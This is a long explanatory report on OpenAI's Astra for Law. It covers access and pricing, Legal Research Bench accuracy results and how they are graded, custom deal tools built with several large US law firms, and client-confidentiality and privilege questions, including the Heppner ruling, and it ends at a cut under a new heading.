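Under the instructions, the model should identify the Supreme Court's ruling as a holding, because the Court had to decide the point to resolve the case. It should address the 1997 opinion and explain that the Supreme Court reversed it. It may mention the dissent, since that sets out the best reading for the other side, but it must not present the dissent as the law.

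A sound answer would be that the distributor still has time, because thirty days from 20 March is 19 April, nine days after the lawyer asked. The answer should link to the statute and to the passage in *Murphy Brothers*. It should also state that it holds only if the distributor did not agree to accept service earlier, a federal court can hear the dispute, and any other served defendants consent.

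In the same example, the process could fail if the search finds the statute and the 1997 opinion but misses the Supreme Court's ruling. The model would then have two real sources, one of them apparently binding, that both support the wrong answer. The 1997 opinion contains no warning because it predates the reversal, which a commercial citator would flag immediately. The lawyer could click on both links, find that the quotations were accurate, and tell the client to give up on federal court even though nine days remained before the deadline.

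### Access, price and later versions

At launch, OpenAI offered Astra for Law only to selected firms, through a programme called Trusted Access that also sets terms for protecting client information. Lawyers at those firms could choose "GPT-6 Astra Law" from the model list in ChatGPT and Codex. They might ask a research question in ChatGPT and discuss the answer there, while Codex suits longer tasks that involve many files.

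Software companies had to wait for an API version, which OpenAI said would be called gpt-6-astra-law. OpenAI named Harvey and Legora among the customers that would be able to build on it, but Riley noted that it came with no date or price. Both start-ups could already use the general model, and in early September Artificial Lawyer published their views on how it helped with legal work. The legal version would give them the index and the instructions, but both companies already sell their own research and drafting tools, and their competitors would be able to use the index and instructions too.

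ChatGPT for Word became generally available the same day. This may have been the more immediate change for many lawyers, because they draft and exchange redlines in Microsoft Word and did not need an invitation to Trusted Access to use ChatGPT there. Partners and outside lawyers also released plugins that connect ChatGPT to legal software.

Two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) introduced an updated version and invited every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access, though requests are not necessarily granted. ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's edition for large organisations, so the invitation extended beyond law firms to companies with their own legal departments, but not to sole practitioners with ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

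The November version appears to run on a newer model. OpenAI called it "our latest model configuration", and the web address of the announcement contains "6-2", which suggests GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the September model. If so, OpenAI replaced the underlying model within two months. Firms benefit from such an upgrade without rebuilding their tools, but they have to repeat their checks. For example, if a firm tested the September version on its leases in October, the results may not hold for the new one.

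As of early December 2026, it was unclear what firms paid for Astra for Law or whether gpt-6-astra-law had opened to API customers. The nearest guide is the API price of the general model, GPT-6 Astra, which started at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a research question would cost $1.90 if the model read 150,000 tokens (roughly 110,000 words) of statutes and opinions and wrote 8,000 tokens. A task with many rounds of searching would cost more, and OpenAI could charge extra for the index. Firms that use GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT Enterprise pay under their own agreements with OpenAI, and their administrators had to switch the model on because OpenAI left it off by default at launch.

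## How accurate Astra for Law is on legal research

For the launch, OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench, a set of US legal research problems. Practising attorneys wrote the problems for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Riley reported that Astra for Law answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. Both ran at their highest reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work longer before it answers.

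Astra for Law scored 15.3 percentage points higher than the general model, which means it got about 40% more questions right. It still failed 46% of the questions, but Vals marks strictly, and an answer can fail even if it reaches the right conclusion.

### How Vals AI writes and grades the questions

Fifteen attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). Each question took about four hours of attorney time. The attorneys invented new facts so that a model could not answer from memory, and kept only questions on which other attorneys would agree. If the law might change, the question gives a date and the model has to answer as of that date.

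In one of the five questions that Vals has made public, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys the trailers and leases them to the haulier for 60 months. Four months after delivery, the compressors fail. The manufacturer then goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty, and the haulier stops paying rent. The task is to determine whether the haulier may stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

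The answer to both questions is no. Under Virginia's commercial code this is a finance lease, so the haulier must keep paying once it has accepted the trailers, even though they don't work, and the finance company gives no implied warranty about their quality. A good answer has to identify those provisions, show that the lease meets the definition of a finance lease, and explain that the haulier's claim is against the bankrupt manufacturer.

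The attorneys also write a rubric for each question, which lists everything a correct answer must contain. The average rubric has 9.4 criteria, and the one for the trailers question has 12. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion.

Vals calculates two scores from the rubric. The weighted score is the share of points that the answers earn. The all-pass score, which Vals treats as the main one, is the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion and all its cited sources check out. If a rubric has one three-point criterion, three two-point criteria and five one-point criteria, an answer that misses a single one-point criterion earns 13 of the 14 points, or 93%, but doesn't count toward the all-pass score.

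The two scores can therefore differ widely. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, earned 85.4% of the points but passed only 42.9% of the questions. On the trailer question, it cited eight authorities, all valid, but failed because it missed one criterion. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria on the same question but also failed, because it cited no authority.

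GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, grades the answers. In a trial on 341 rubric items, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time on average. On whole answers, it differed from the attorneys' majority about 13% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues found no sign that models favour answers from their own maker, because each of the three models they considered as judges agreed least with the attorneys on its own maker's answers. This doesn't rule out favouritism, since a judge could disagree with the attorneys by being too generous, but GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict overall.

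### What OpenAI's comparison measured

Both systems would have scored somewhat differently on another set of 200 questions. The usual margin of error for scores like these is about 7 points either way, which gives a range of 47% to 61% for Astra for Law and 32% to 45% for GPT-6 Astra. The ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, but its size is less certain. If the two scores were independent, the gain could be from about 6 to 25 points. The range is probably narrower because both systems answered the same questions, but calculating it precisely would require both systems' results on each question.

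The baseline score is odd because 38.7% of 200 questions is 77.4, which isn't a whole number. Riley did not explain how OpenAI combined its results. An average over three runs would fit both scores, since 232 passes in 600 attempts is 38.7% and 324 in 600 is 54%. OpenAI could also have dropped one question from the baseline's total, since 77 of 199 is also 38.7%. Repeated runs would reduce the effect of chance within each question, but not the margin of error from using only 200 questions.

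A more important limitation is that OpenAI compared Astra for Law only with GPT-6 Astra without the legal additions, not with a rival, a commercial research service or a lawyer. The test is good evidence that the additions help the model. But it does not separate the effect of the index from that of the instructions, so a firm cannot tell whether it would get most of the benefit by writing its own good instructions.

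Two other results suggest that better search accounts for some of the gain. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases. On a separate audited set of questions, it retrieved up to 54% more of the target passages from the correct opinions. Retrieving the right passage matters because a model given the wrong paragraph of an opinion can misstate the case. But both figures are relative, so a 24% gain could mean finding 62 of 100 reference cases instead of 50, or about 25 instead of 20. "Up to" means that 54% was the best of several results.

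Earlier models depended heavily on what they could look up. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the search tools from the 13 models they tested, the average all-pass score fell by 22.5 points, and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 40.0% to 6.8%. But searching more did not help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and scored 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 and scored 42.9%. An index that returns the right passage early may therefore help more than a model that keeps searching.

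OpenAI used the 200 questions Vals licenses to other companies, not the 208 it keeps secret. A developer with a licence can study where its product fails and adjust the instructions or the search until it does better, which raises the score on those questions more than on new ones. The reported results do not show whether OpenAI did this, so a run on the secret questions would be a better test.

OpenAI's announcement also had a section on improving end-to-end legal workflows, but the scores Riley reported were all for research. Legal Research Bench leaves out negotiation, strategy and client advice because, unlike research questions, they don't have fixed answers that attorneys can agree on in advance. The 54% score is therefore weak evidence of how well Astra for Law drafts a contract.

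### Wrong answers and incomplete ones

How serious the 46% failure rate is depends on how the answers failed. Drozdov and colleagues found that, across the 13 earlier models, about 41% of failures missed at least one three-point criterion, meaning the answer got something central wrong or omitted it. About 6% of failures met the whole rubric but cited a web address that was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. The rest, a little over half, missed only criteria worth one or two points.

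If Astra for Law's failures split in the same proportions as the earlier models' failures, about 19 of every 100 answers would miss a central point and another 27 would be incomplete or badly sourced. This estimate is rough because the earlier models passed fewer questions, and a stronger system may fail differently.

The smaller omissions can still matter because many of the one-point and two-point criteria require a particular statute, a controlling case or a reading of a rule. An answer that correctly tells the haulier to keep paying but leaves out the statute is of some use as advice but very little use in a brief. A supervising lawyer could add the missing authority in a few minutes, but the answer wouldn't show her that it was missing. She would also have a lot to read. The attorneys' model answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most verbose of the 13 models, wrote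 about 2,320.

The 13 models failed most often on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on the first kind. This is a problem for a research product because lawyers spend more time on questions where the authorities conflict than on questions a single statute settles.

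Astra for Law has no citator, yet the models passed 28.7% of the questions about whether a rule was still good law, slightly above their overall pass rate of 27.2%. This suggests that a model can sometimes work out a rule's status by reading later decisions. However, only 66 of the 413 questions test this, and a pass rate below 30% is probably too low for most litigators to give up their citator.

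### GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard

Vals publishes its own results on the 208 secret questions. As of 5 November 2026, the leaderboard on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) page listed 91 models but not Astra for Law. GPT-6 Astra was 36th, with an all-pass score of 39.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 55.8%, one question ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which all scored 55.3%.

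The scores are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's because the questions are different. But Vals divided its questions into two sets with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on each. A rough comparison therefore seems fair, and it puts Astra for Law's 54% about level with the best general models. Vals gave those models web search, access to CourtListener, and tools for reading and storing pages, but no special legal index or law-firm settings. OpenAI's additions seem to have raised GPT-6 Astra's legal research from middling to the level of the leading models, but not above it.

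Access to CourtListener alone appears to add little. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% in Vals's test, where it could search CourtListener, and 38.7% in OpenAI's baseline, where it had only web search. Astra for Law's gain probably comes from the other materials in the index, a better way of searching the opinions, or the instructions. This is a loose inference, since Vals and OpenAI ran the model with different software and may have used different reasoning settings.

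GPT-6 Astra passed 82 of the 208 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, passed 100. GPT-6 Astra used 1.5 million tokens and 25 minutes per question, compared with about 7.5 million tokens and 77 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference may explain the lower score, although Muse Spark 1.3 Max passed 115 questions with even fewer tokens and about five minutes per question.

GPT-6 Astra cost $10.58 per question in Vals's test, more than five times the $1.90 that a query with 150,000 input tokens would cost. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59. An hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than either model, so for most firms the time spent checking the answer will matter more than the token price.

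The results also differ greatly by area of law. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's all-pass score in each area next to the highest score of any model.

| Area of law | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Best model in that area |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | 30 | 77% | 80% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 53% | 70% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 41% | 63% |
| Immigration | 11 | 36% | 55% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 33% | 63% |
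| Criminal | 57 | 30% | 60% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 26% | 55% |
| Family | 22 | 18% | 45% |

Some of these groups are very small (the 18% for family law is four questions out of 22), and a question can belong to more than one. Still, the gap is large in business and commercial law, a staple of the big firms that OpenAI first approached. A firm that reads only the overall score could be badly misled about accuracy in its own practice area. Astra for Law's 54% may mislead in the same way, since it is also an average across areas.

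OpenAI's launch scores are for the September version of Astra for Law and may not hold for the November update.

### How lawyers compare

Drozdov and colleagues did not report how lawyers would score on the same questions. The closest evidence is an earlier study described on Vals AI's *Industry Reports* page. Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) and compared their answers with those of a group of lawyers. The AI products were at least as accurate as the lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

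That study used different questions and a different scoring system, so its results can't be compared with Astra for Law's 54%, but it is a reason not to assume that a lawyer would pass 90% or 100% of Legal Research Bench. The rubrics are demanding, and a competent associate with a few hours might also leave out one required point in nine. However, the associate can tell the partner which parts of her answer she is unsure about, an advantage the score doesn't measure. Drozdov and colleagues list flagging uncertainty as something future tests should cover.

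### Harvey's and Legora's tests

Harvey and Legora tried the general model when it came out in early September. Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, called GPT-6 Astra a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. He said it separated documents from established records, pointed out unsupported assumptions and turned gaps into drafting proposals, Artificial Lawyer reported. Harvey gave no score, and its assessment is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Harvey may have been testing drafting and document review more than research, though.

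Legora tested GPT-6 Astra on a financial-statement tie-out, which means checking every number in a set of draft accounts against the supporting records and the previous year's accounts. Legora had planted four errors, including a £500,000 gap in the note on revenue. According to Legora's published figures, the model worked through 41 documents in one run and found all four. It also repeated every check the previous model had got right and completed about 50 more.

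Legora reported an improvement of nearly 40% on the tie-out task, but an average improvement of about 3% across its whole benchmark. The average is the better guide to legal work, because a tie-out mostly involves comparing numbers. Legora (2026) describes the benchmark as real legal cases run inside the system its customers use. Scores therefore depend on Legora's software as well as the model, and a firm using GPT-6 Astra directly might see a different change.

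Harvey has its own public benchmark for longer tasks, called Legal Agent Benchmark. The model receives an instruction and the documents from a client's matter, and has to produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). This is closer to what an associate does than answering a research question, and the grading is all or nothing.

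Vals AI ran this benchmark on 44 models. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model behind the September version of Astra for Law, met 94.6% of the criteria but fully completed only 16.3% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% and completed 27.1%. Small error rates add up in long tasks. A model with an independent 94.6% chance of meeting each of 33 criteria would meet all of them only about 16% of the time. A lawyer reviewing such work will usually find most of it sound, but has to read all of it because at least one thing usually needs fixing.

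### Invented citations

The best-known errors of legal AI are invented cases, which neither an all-pass score nor a weighted score counts separately. The standard reference is *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study of leading commercial legal research tools. Drozdov and colleagues cite its finding that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and related work showing that general models without legal databases made up authorities far more often. The tools in the Stanford study are now two years old, and their hallucination rates can't be compared with Astra for Law's 46%, because an answer that invents nothing can still fail Vals's test by leaving something out.

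Vals's source check gives more recent evidence, but only about part of the problem. In 4.3% of all runs, the 13 models from early 2026 wrote an answer that met every criterion but failed because of a bad link. The total with bad links could be higher, since some answers that failed for other reasons may have had them too. A broken link is less serious than an invented case because the authority may exist at another address, but a lawyer still has to check.

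The public hallucination tracker lists 2,203 court matters, but this count doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. The count reflects lawyers' failure to check as much as software errors, since each invented case in a brief got past the lawyer who signed it.

Astra for Law links to its sources, which should make invented cases rarer, but the launch results OpenAI reported don't include a rate of invented citations. Links help less with omitted sources, the failure Vals found most often, because a lawyer can check every link and still not discover that a source is missing.

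## The tools built with Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Cooley

The legal search index holds public law, but deal lawyers also rely on their firm's private material, such as its playbooks, the agreements it negotiated for earlier clients and its own way of working through a data room. OpenAI engineers have been working inside large US firms to build tools around this material. Riley named three of these firms at the launch. Sullivan & Cromwell has an agreement analyzer, Ropes & Gray is getting a diligence system, and Cooley's tool is called GO Public. The tools run on ChatGPT Enterprise.

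### Early access, custom tools and advice to OpenAI

Press reports did not clearly distinguish between the firms' different relationships with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) listed Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Cooley with Latham & Watkins and Wachtell Lipton as having worked with OpenAI on "testing and developing legal AI applications". Lewallen's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (2026) mentioned early access in the headline and joint development in the line below it. A reader could easily conclude that all five firms had both Astra for Law and a tool of their own.

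Every firm with early access to Astra for Law gets the same index and instructions, while a custom tool follows one firm's methods and uses that firm's files. A firm could have either without the other. OpenAI's announcement describes the custom tools under a separate heading, "Build ChatGPT around your firm's expertise". It is unclear how much these tools use the legal search index. A diligence tool might hardly need it, since most of the answers are in the data room. Latham was instead advising OpenAI on how to design controls over client information.

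Several of these firms are also OpenAI's own lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell's web page on its AI practice lists OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its $38 billion computing agreement with Amazon's cloud business and its chip deal with AMD. Wachtell is OpenAI's longtime outside counsel and advised on the $122 billion fundraising OpenAI announced in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026). Pau and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep* that OpenAI also picked Cooley and Wachtell to prepare it for a stock market listing. Ropes & Gray represented the investors Advent and Bain when they put money into the OpenAI Deployment Company (Ropes & Gray, 2026), the engineering business that Cooley helped OpenAI set up.

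There is no sign that any of this legal work depended on a firm building a tool. But a firm that earns large fees from OpenAI has a reason to cooperate with it, so these firms' involvement is weaker evidence of demand than that of firms with no such tie.

### How engineers fit ChatGPT to one firm

A lawyer with a ChatGPT Enterprise account can already upload a draft contract and ask for a review, but she has to find the right playbook, pick earlier agreements to compare and explain the steps she wants. A colleague will do all of this differently. A custom tool has these choices built in.

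It is unclear whether the engineers who worked with the law firms came from OpenAI's Deployment Company, but the closest available account of how they work is about that company's customers in general. According to *OpenAI Deployment Company Makes Enterprise AI Deployment the Next Battleground*, the company's engineers consult front-line staff and managers before they build anything. ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch* quotes OpenAI as saying that the engineers also redesign "critical workflows", so the customer may have to change how its staff work.

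A law firm's front-line staff are mostly associates, who know which clauses the partners always ask about and where the other side tends to hide awkward ones. Engineers would have to turn that knowledge into written instructions, decide which files the model may read at each step, and set the format of the output. They could then run the tool on deals the firm has already closed and compare its findings with the lawyers'. The firm would learn more about its own work from this test than from a public benchmark, but the lawyers' findings are a reliable standard only if they missed nothing.

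### Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyzer

The analyzer reviews the draft of a new deal using the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected agreements from earlier deals. It looks for risks, including those that appear only when a lawyer reads several clauses together, then proposes redlines and drafts advice based on them.

In a loan agreement, for example, it helps to read clauses together. One clause may let the borrower move a limited amount of property to a foreign subsidiary. Another may let that subsidiary pass on whatever it receives to a company that the agreement doesn't restrict. Each clause could pass a playbook check on its own, but together they let the borrower put valuable property beyond its lenders' reach. The clothing retailer J.Crew did roughly this in 2016, when it moved much of the value of its trademarks away from its lenders.

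A lenders' lawyer who ran such a draft through an analyzer would want to see both clauses side by side, the wording an earlier agreement used to close the gap, and a redline that limits what the subsidiary can pass on. She would then have to decide whether the earlier agreement is a fair model. The firm may have won that wording when credit was scarce and borrowers had little bargaining power. A strong borrower will strike it out, and the client will have wasted a round of negotiation. The tool's usefulness therefore depends heavily on who selects the precedents and how carefully.

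She also has to check the draft advice against what the client wants. A bank desperate to join the loan may accept a gap that another bank would refuse, and she couldn't tell that from the draft agreement.

Sullivan & Cromwell itself announced the tool, and its site lists a Bloomberg Law piece dated 1 October in which John Savva, a lawyer at the firm, discussed the work. As of early December 2026, it was unclear how many of the firm's lawyers used the analyzer. The most informative figures would be the share of proposed redlines that lawyers keep and the number they have to add themselves.

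### Ropes & Gray's diligence system

Ropes & Gray's system was still in development a week after the launch. Sugue (2026), in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence*, reported that the firm wants it to produce "issue-level" reports within hours, work that now takes teams of lawyers several days. These reports set out the problems in a deal, such as missing consents or pending lawsuits, instead of summarising each document. The system follows the steps the firm's lawyers take in a data room and traces each finding to its source. Lawyers remain responsible for the output. The time saving is a design goal, and the firm gave no results and no date for putting the system into use.

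In an invented example, an investment fund wants to buy all the shares of Halden, which makes scheduling software for hospitals. One of the 1,100 files in the data room is a 2021 contract with a hospital group that brings in 18% of Halden's revenue. Section 14 bars either side from assigning the contract without the other's written consent.

That clause alone probably wouldn't affect the deal. When a buyer purchases a company's shares, the company remains a party to its contracts, so US courts generally don't treat the sale as an assignment. But section 1 of the contract defines "assign" to include any change in who controls Halden, so the sale requires the hospital group's consent. A 2023 amendment, scanned into a different folder, lets the group end the contract on 30 days' notice if Halden changes hands without that consent.

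The system would have to recognise that the contract and the amendment belong together. It would read section 14, trace the word "assign" to its definition, and add the amendment's termination right. Then it would search the data room for a consent letter and find none. The report would contain one finding: the largest customer must consent to the sale, no consent is on file, and the company could lose 18% of its revenue on a month's notice. The finding would link to the three passages and the revenue figure.

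The lawyer opens the links. She checks that no later amendment changed the definition and that the fund still plans to buy the shares rather than Halden's assets. She might ask the deal team whether the seller should get the hospital group's consent before signing or whether to make it a condition of closing. The tool can't settle that. Approaching the hospital group early could leak the sale and invite it to ask for a lower price, while waiting leaves the fund exposed for longer.

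If the system had read section 14 without the definition, it would have marked the contract as harmless, and the source links would not have helped. To catch such a miss, the lawyer has to reread contracts that the system marked as clean. If there are 400 of these and she rereads 60 at random without finding a mistake, there could still be a dozen or more missed clauses among the 400. She would do better to reread the contracts with the biggest customers, where a miss would cost the client most.

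Speed matters most in a competitive auction, where several bidders read the same data room against the same deadline. A bidder that learns about the hospital contract on the first day can adjust its price before making an offer, but by the fifth day it may already have bid. Julie Jones, the chair of Ropes & Gray, said the goal was to apply its lawyers' experience "earlier in the process". The firm also uses other AI tools and has avoided relying on a single platform.

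### Cooley's GO Public

Cooley's tool, GO Public, drafts the registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO) and updates it throughout when the deal changes. In the United States, a company selling shares to the public for the first time files this statement, usually on Form S-1, to describe its business, finances, risks and the terms of the sale. Cooley (2025) called the form one of the most important and time-consuming parts of an IPO when it released IPO GO, a separate, searchable guide with advice on drafting each component.

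The second function is harder than it sounds. In another invented example, a founder owns 36 million of a company's 60 million shares. The company plans to sell 10 million new shares at $20 each, which would raise $200 million before costs and leave the founder with 51.4% of the votes. Demand is strong, so the banks raise the offering to 12 million shares.

The proceeds rise to $240 million, and the lawyers have to correct the cover page, the summary, the planned uses of the money and the ownership table. The founder's share also falls to exactly 50%. US stock exchanges excuse a company from some governance rules, such as having a majority of independent directors, if one person or group holds more than half the votes. The draft probably included a statement that the company would qualify and a warning to investors about it. Both are now wrong, but they may not contain any of the numbers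 that changed, so a search for "10 million" could miss them.

A tool that traces such links could save a tired associate from a bad mistake, but it could also make some errors harder to see. When people update a filing by hand, a wrong figure often contradicts a right one elsewhere, and a reader can notice the contradiction. If the tool starts from a wrong share count and carries it through perfectly, the figures all match and there is no contradiction to notice. The lawyers therefore have to check the starting figures against the company's records and the banks' instructions, as well as read the draft for consistency. Investors can sue the company and its directors over material misstatements in the filing.

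It was unclear in early December 2026 whether any company had filed an S-1 prepared with GO Public.

### Wachtell and the other firms

Wachtell worked with OpenAI to explore possible uses of the models, but unlike the other three firms, it has no named tool. It has an unusual reason to be interested, because it is known for charging by the deal rather than by the hour, so its fee need not shrink if its lawyers finish a review sooner.

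Other firms had signed up with OpenAI before Astra for Law existed. Shortall's *Dentons enters partnership with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gave Dentons's offices in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East early access to new models, ChatGPT Enterprise for all staff, and technical help building tools through the API. Dentons called it one of the first direct collaborations between a global law firm and OpenAI.

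Willkie (2026) announced a broader collaboration in July. The New York firm employs its own AI engineers and expected them to use Codex to design and test its platforms. Jason Boehmig, who leads OpenAI's legal products, said the future belonged to firms that put coding "directly into the hands of their lawyers and technologists". Under this arrangement, the firm's staff do more of the building and keep more of what they learn, but only firms that can afford to employ engineers can adopt it.

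Usage figures are available for the Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin, but they cover general use of ChatGPT and Codex. In addition to the savings on conflict checks and recruitment research, OpenAI's *Gilbert + Tobin* reports that the firm avoided a day of manual work in preparing audit reports across 300 entities. These figures give little indication of how well a custom deal tool performs.

OpenAI's engineers seem not to have built tools for any more firms by early December. In November, OpenAI invited all ChatGPT Enterprise customers to request Astra for Law. This widened access to the model, which is much easier to supply than engineers. Some firms also chose other builders. On 3 December, Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026) announced custom products for Simpson Thacher, a leading adviser to private equity funds. The first will help with side letters, the separate agreements in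 which each investor in a new fund negotiates its own terms. One fundraising can involve several hundred of them, and associates now search earlier deals by hand for the right clause. Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer does a very similar job with precedents, so OpenAI has competition for this kind of work.

### What each side gains, and who else might benefit

The firms get help from engineers they would struggle to hire, a tool that follows their own methods, and some publicity. OpenAI gets a close view of legal work, well-known clients to cite to other customers, and a reason for each firm to keep paying for ChatGPT Enterprise. It is unclear who pays for the engineers' time. Ropes & Gray disclosed no financial terms.

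A firm may worry more about what happens to its know-how. Its partners might spend months explaining to OpenAI's engineers which diligence risks they treat as serious and which they ignore. If those engineers then work with a rival firm, they may leave every file behind and still remember what made the first tool work. OpenAI says that, by default, it doesn't train its models on business customers' data. That should keep a firm's playbook out of the next model, but it doesn't cover what the engineers have learned. A contract could restrict how they reuse that knowledge, but it is unclear whether any of these firms obtained such a term.

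Sullivan & Cromwell also has to keep OpenAI's engineers away from the files of two clients, xAI and Thinking Machines, because both companies compete with OpenAI.

A&O Shearman, a large international firm, took the opposite approach and decided to sell its know-how. Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools* described four agents that Harvey built with the firm's senior lawyers. The agents were for antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review, and the firm planned to offer them to clients and other law firms.

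The risk is also smaller than it first looks, because legal know-how already spreads between firms. The other side can learn something about a firm's playbook from every redline, and associates take their habits with them when they change firms. Cooley probably has the least to lose, since anyone can read a filed S-1 on the regulator's website. Ropes & Gray may have more at stake, because the other side in a deal never sees how its lawyers rank the problems in a data room, and the engineers have to learn that ranking to build the system.

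## How client information is protected

A law firm can decide how much of its own know-how to share with OpenAI, but it has far less freedom with client information. Each US state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers, and most base them on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case or deal, whoever it came from, unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or a listed exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to keep outsiders from accessing that information.

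### What the ethics opinions ask of lawyers

The ABA applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The ABA was mainly concerned about "self-learning" tools, which keep what lawyers type and may use it in later answers. One client's secret could appear in an answer for another client, even if only one firm uses the tool. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting that client's information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. They should also read the terms and privacy policy of any AI tool they use, or consult someone who has.

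Astra for Law is probably not self-learning in this sense, because OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. A firm may therefore not need each client's consent under Opinion 512, though a client can still set its own conditions.

Ethics opinions are advisory and vary by state. Florida's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, recommends getting consent before disclosing confidential information to any outside AI program. The advice was still changing in late 2026. Bressler's *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (2026), a November round-up of law firm risk news, listed new material on AI ethics from the New York State Bar and a Florida ethics opinion open for comment.

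### Privilege and the Heppner ruling

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality limits what she may disclose. Attorney-client privilege, which covers much less, limits what a court can make her or the client disclose. It protects communications that the client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice and that both kept confidential. A supplier's invoices in a lawyer's file, for example, are confidential, but the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand them. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation.

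In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled on how privilege applies to chats with a public AI system, a question he believed no US court had answered before. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

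Rakoff held that neither privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between client and lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and pass data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the chats harder to decide, since Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But the lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant sometimes does. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had not asked for the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

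A footnote may matter more to law firms. Heppner had typed in some information from his lawyers, and Rakoff said that even if it had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic. A client who pastes a firm's advice into a personal chatbot account could lose protection in the same way, no matter how carefully the firm has set up its own systems.

The ruling is narrower than some early commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejected the claim that using AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege. Rakoff left open whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected and whether a non-public tool would change the result (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A federal court in Michigan had just treated an unrepresented party's ChatGPT use as protected work product, but that was a civil case, and the federal civil rules expressly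 protect material a party prepares for its own lawsuit. Rakoff also disagreed with a 2021 decision from his own court that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. None of these trial court rulings binds other judges.

Commentators disagreed about whether he was right. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* broadly supported him on privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, called the ruling flawed and said it threatened the access to legal services that AI can provide. They asked whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege.

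A lawyer who uses Astra for Law on a client's case has a much stronger claim to protection than Heppner did, because she is the lawyer, her notes for a lawsuit are ordinary work product, and OpenAI doesn't train on them by default. An opponent might still argue that her chats aren't confidential because OpenAI stores them. Rakoff cited a January 2026 order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that gave little weight to users' privacy in chats a public AI platform keeps in the normal course of business. The opponent's argument would probably fail against a firm with a business contract, since lawyers have long kept privileged email on other companies' servers.

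The risk is greater in companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise across all departments. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argued that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. A sales manager who asks ChatGPT whether a discount breaks competition law, without involving the legal department, does roughly what Heppner did. The article advised companies to have their lawyers oversee such use.

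### Who gets Trusted Access

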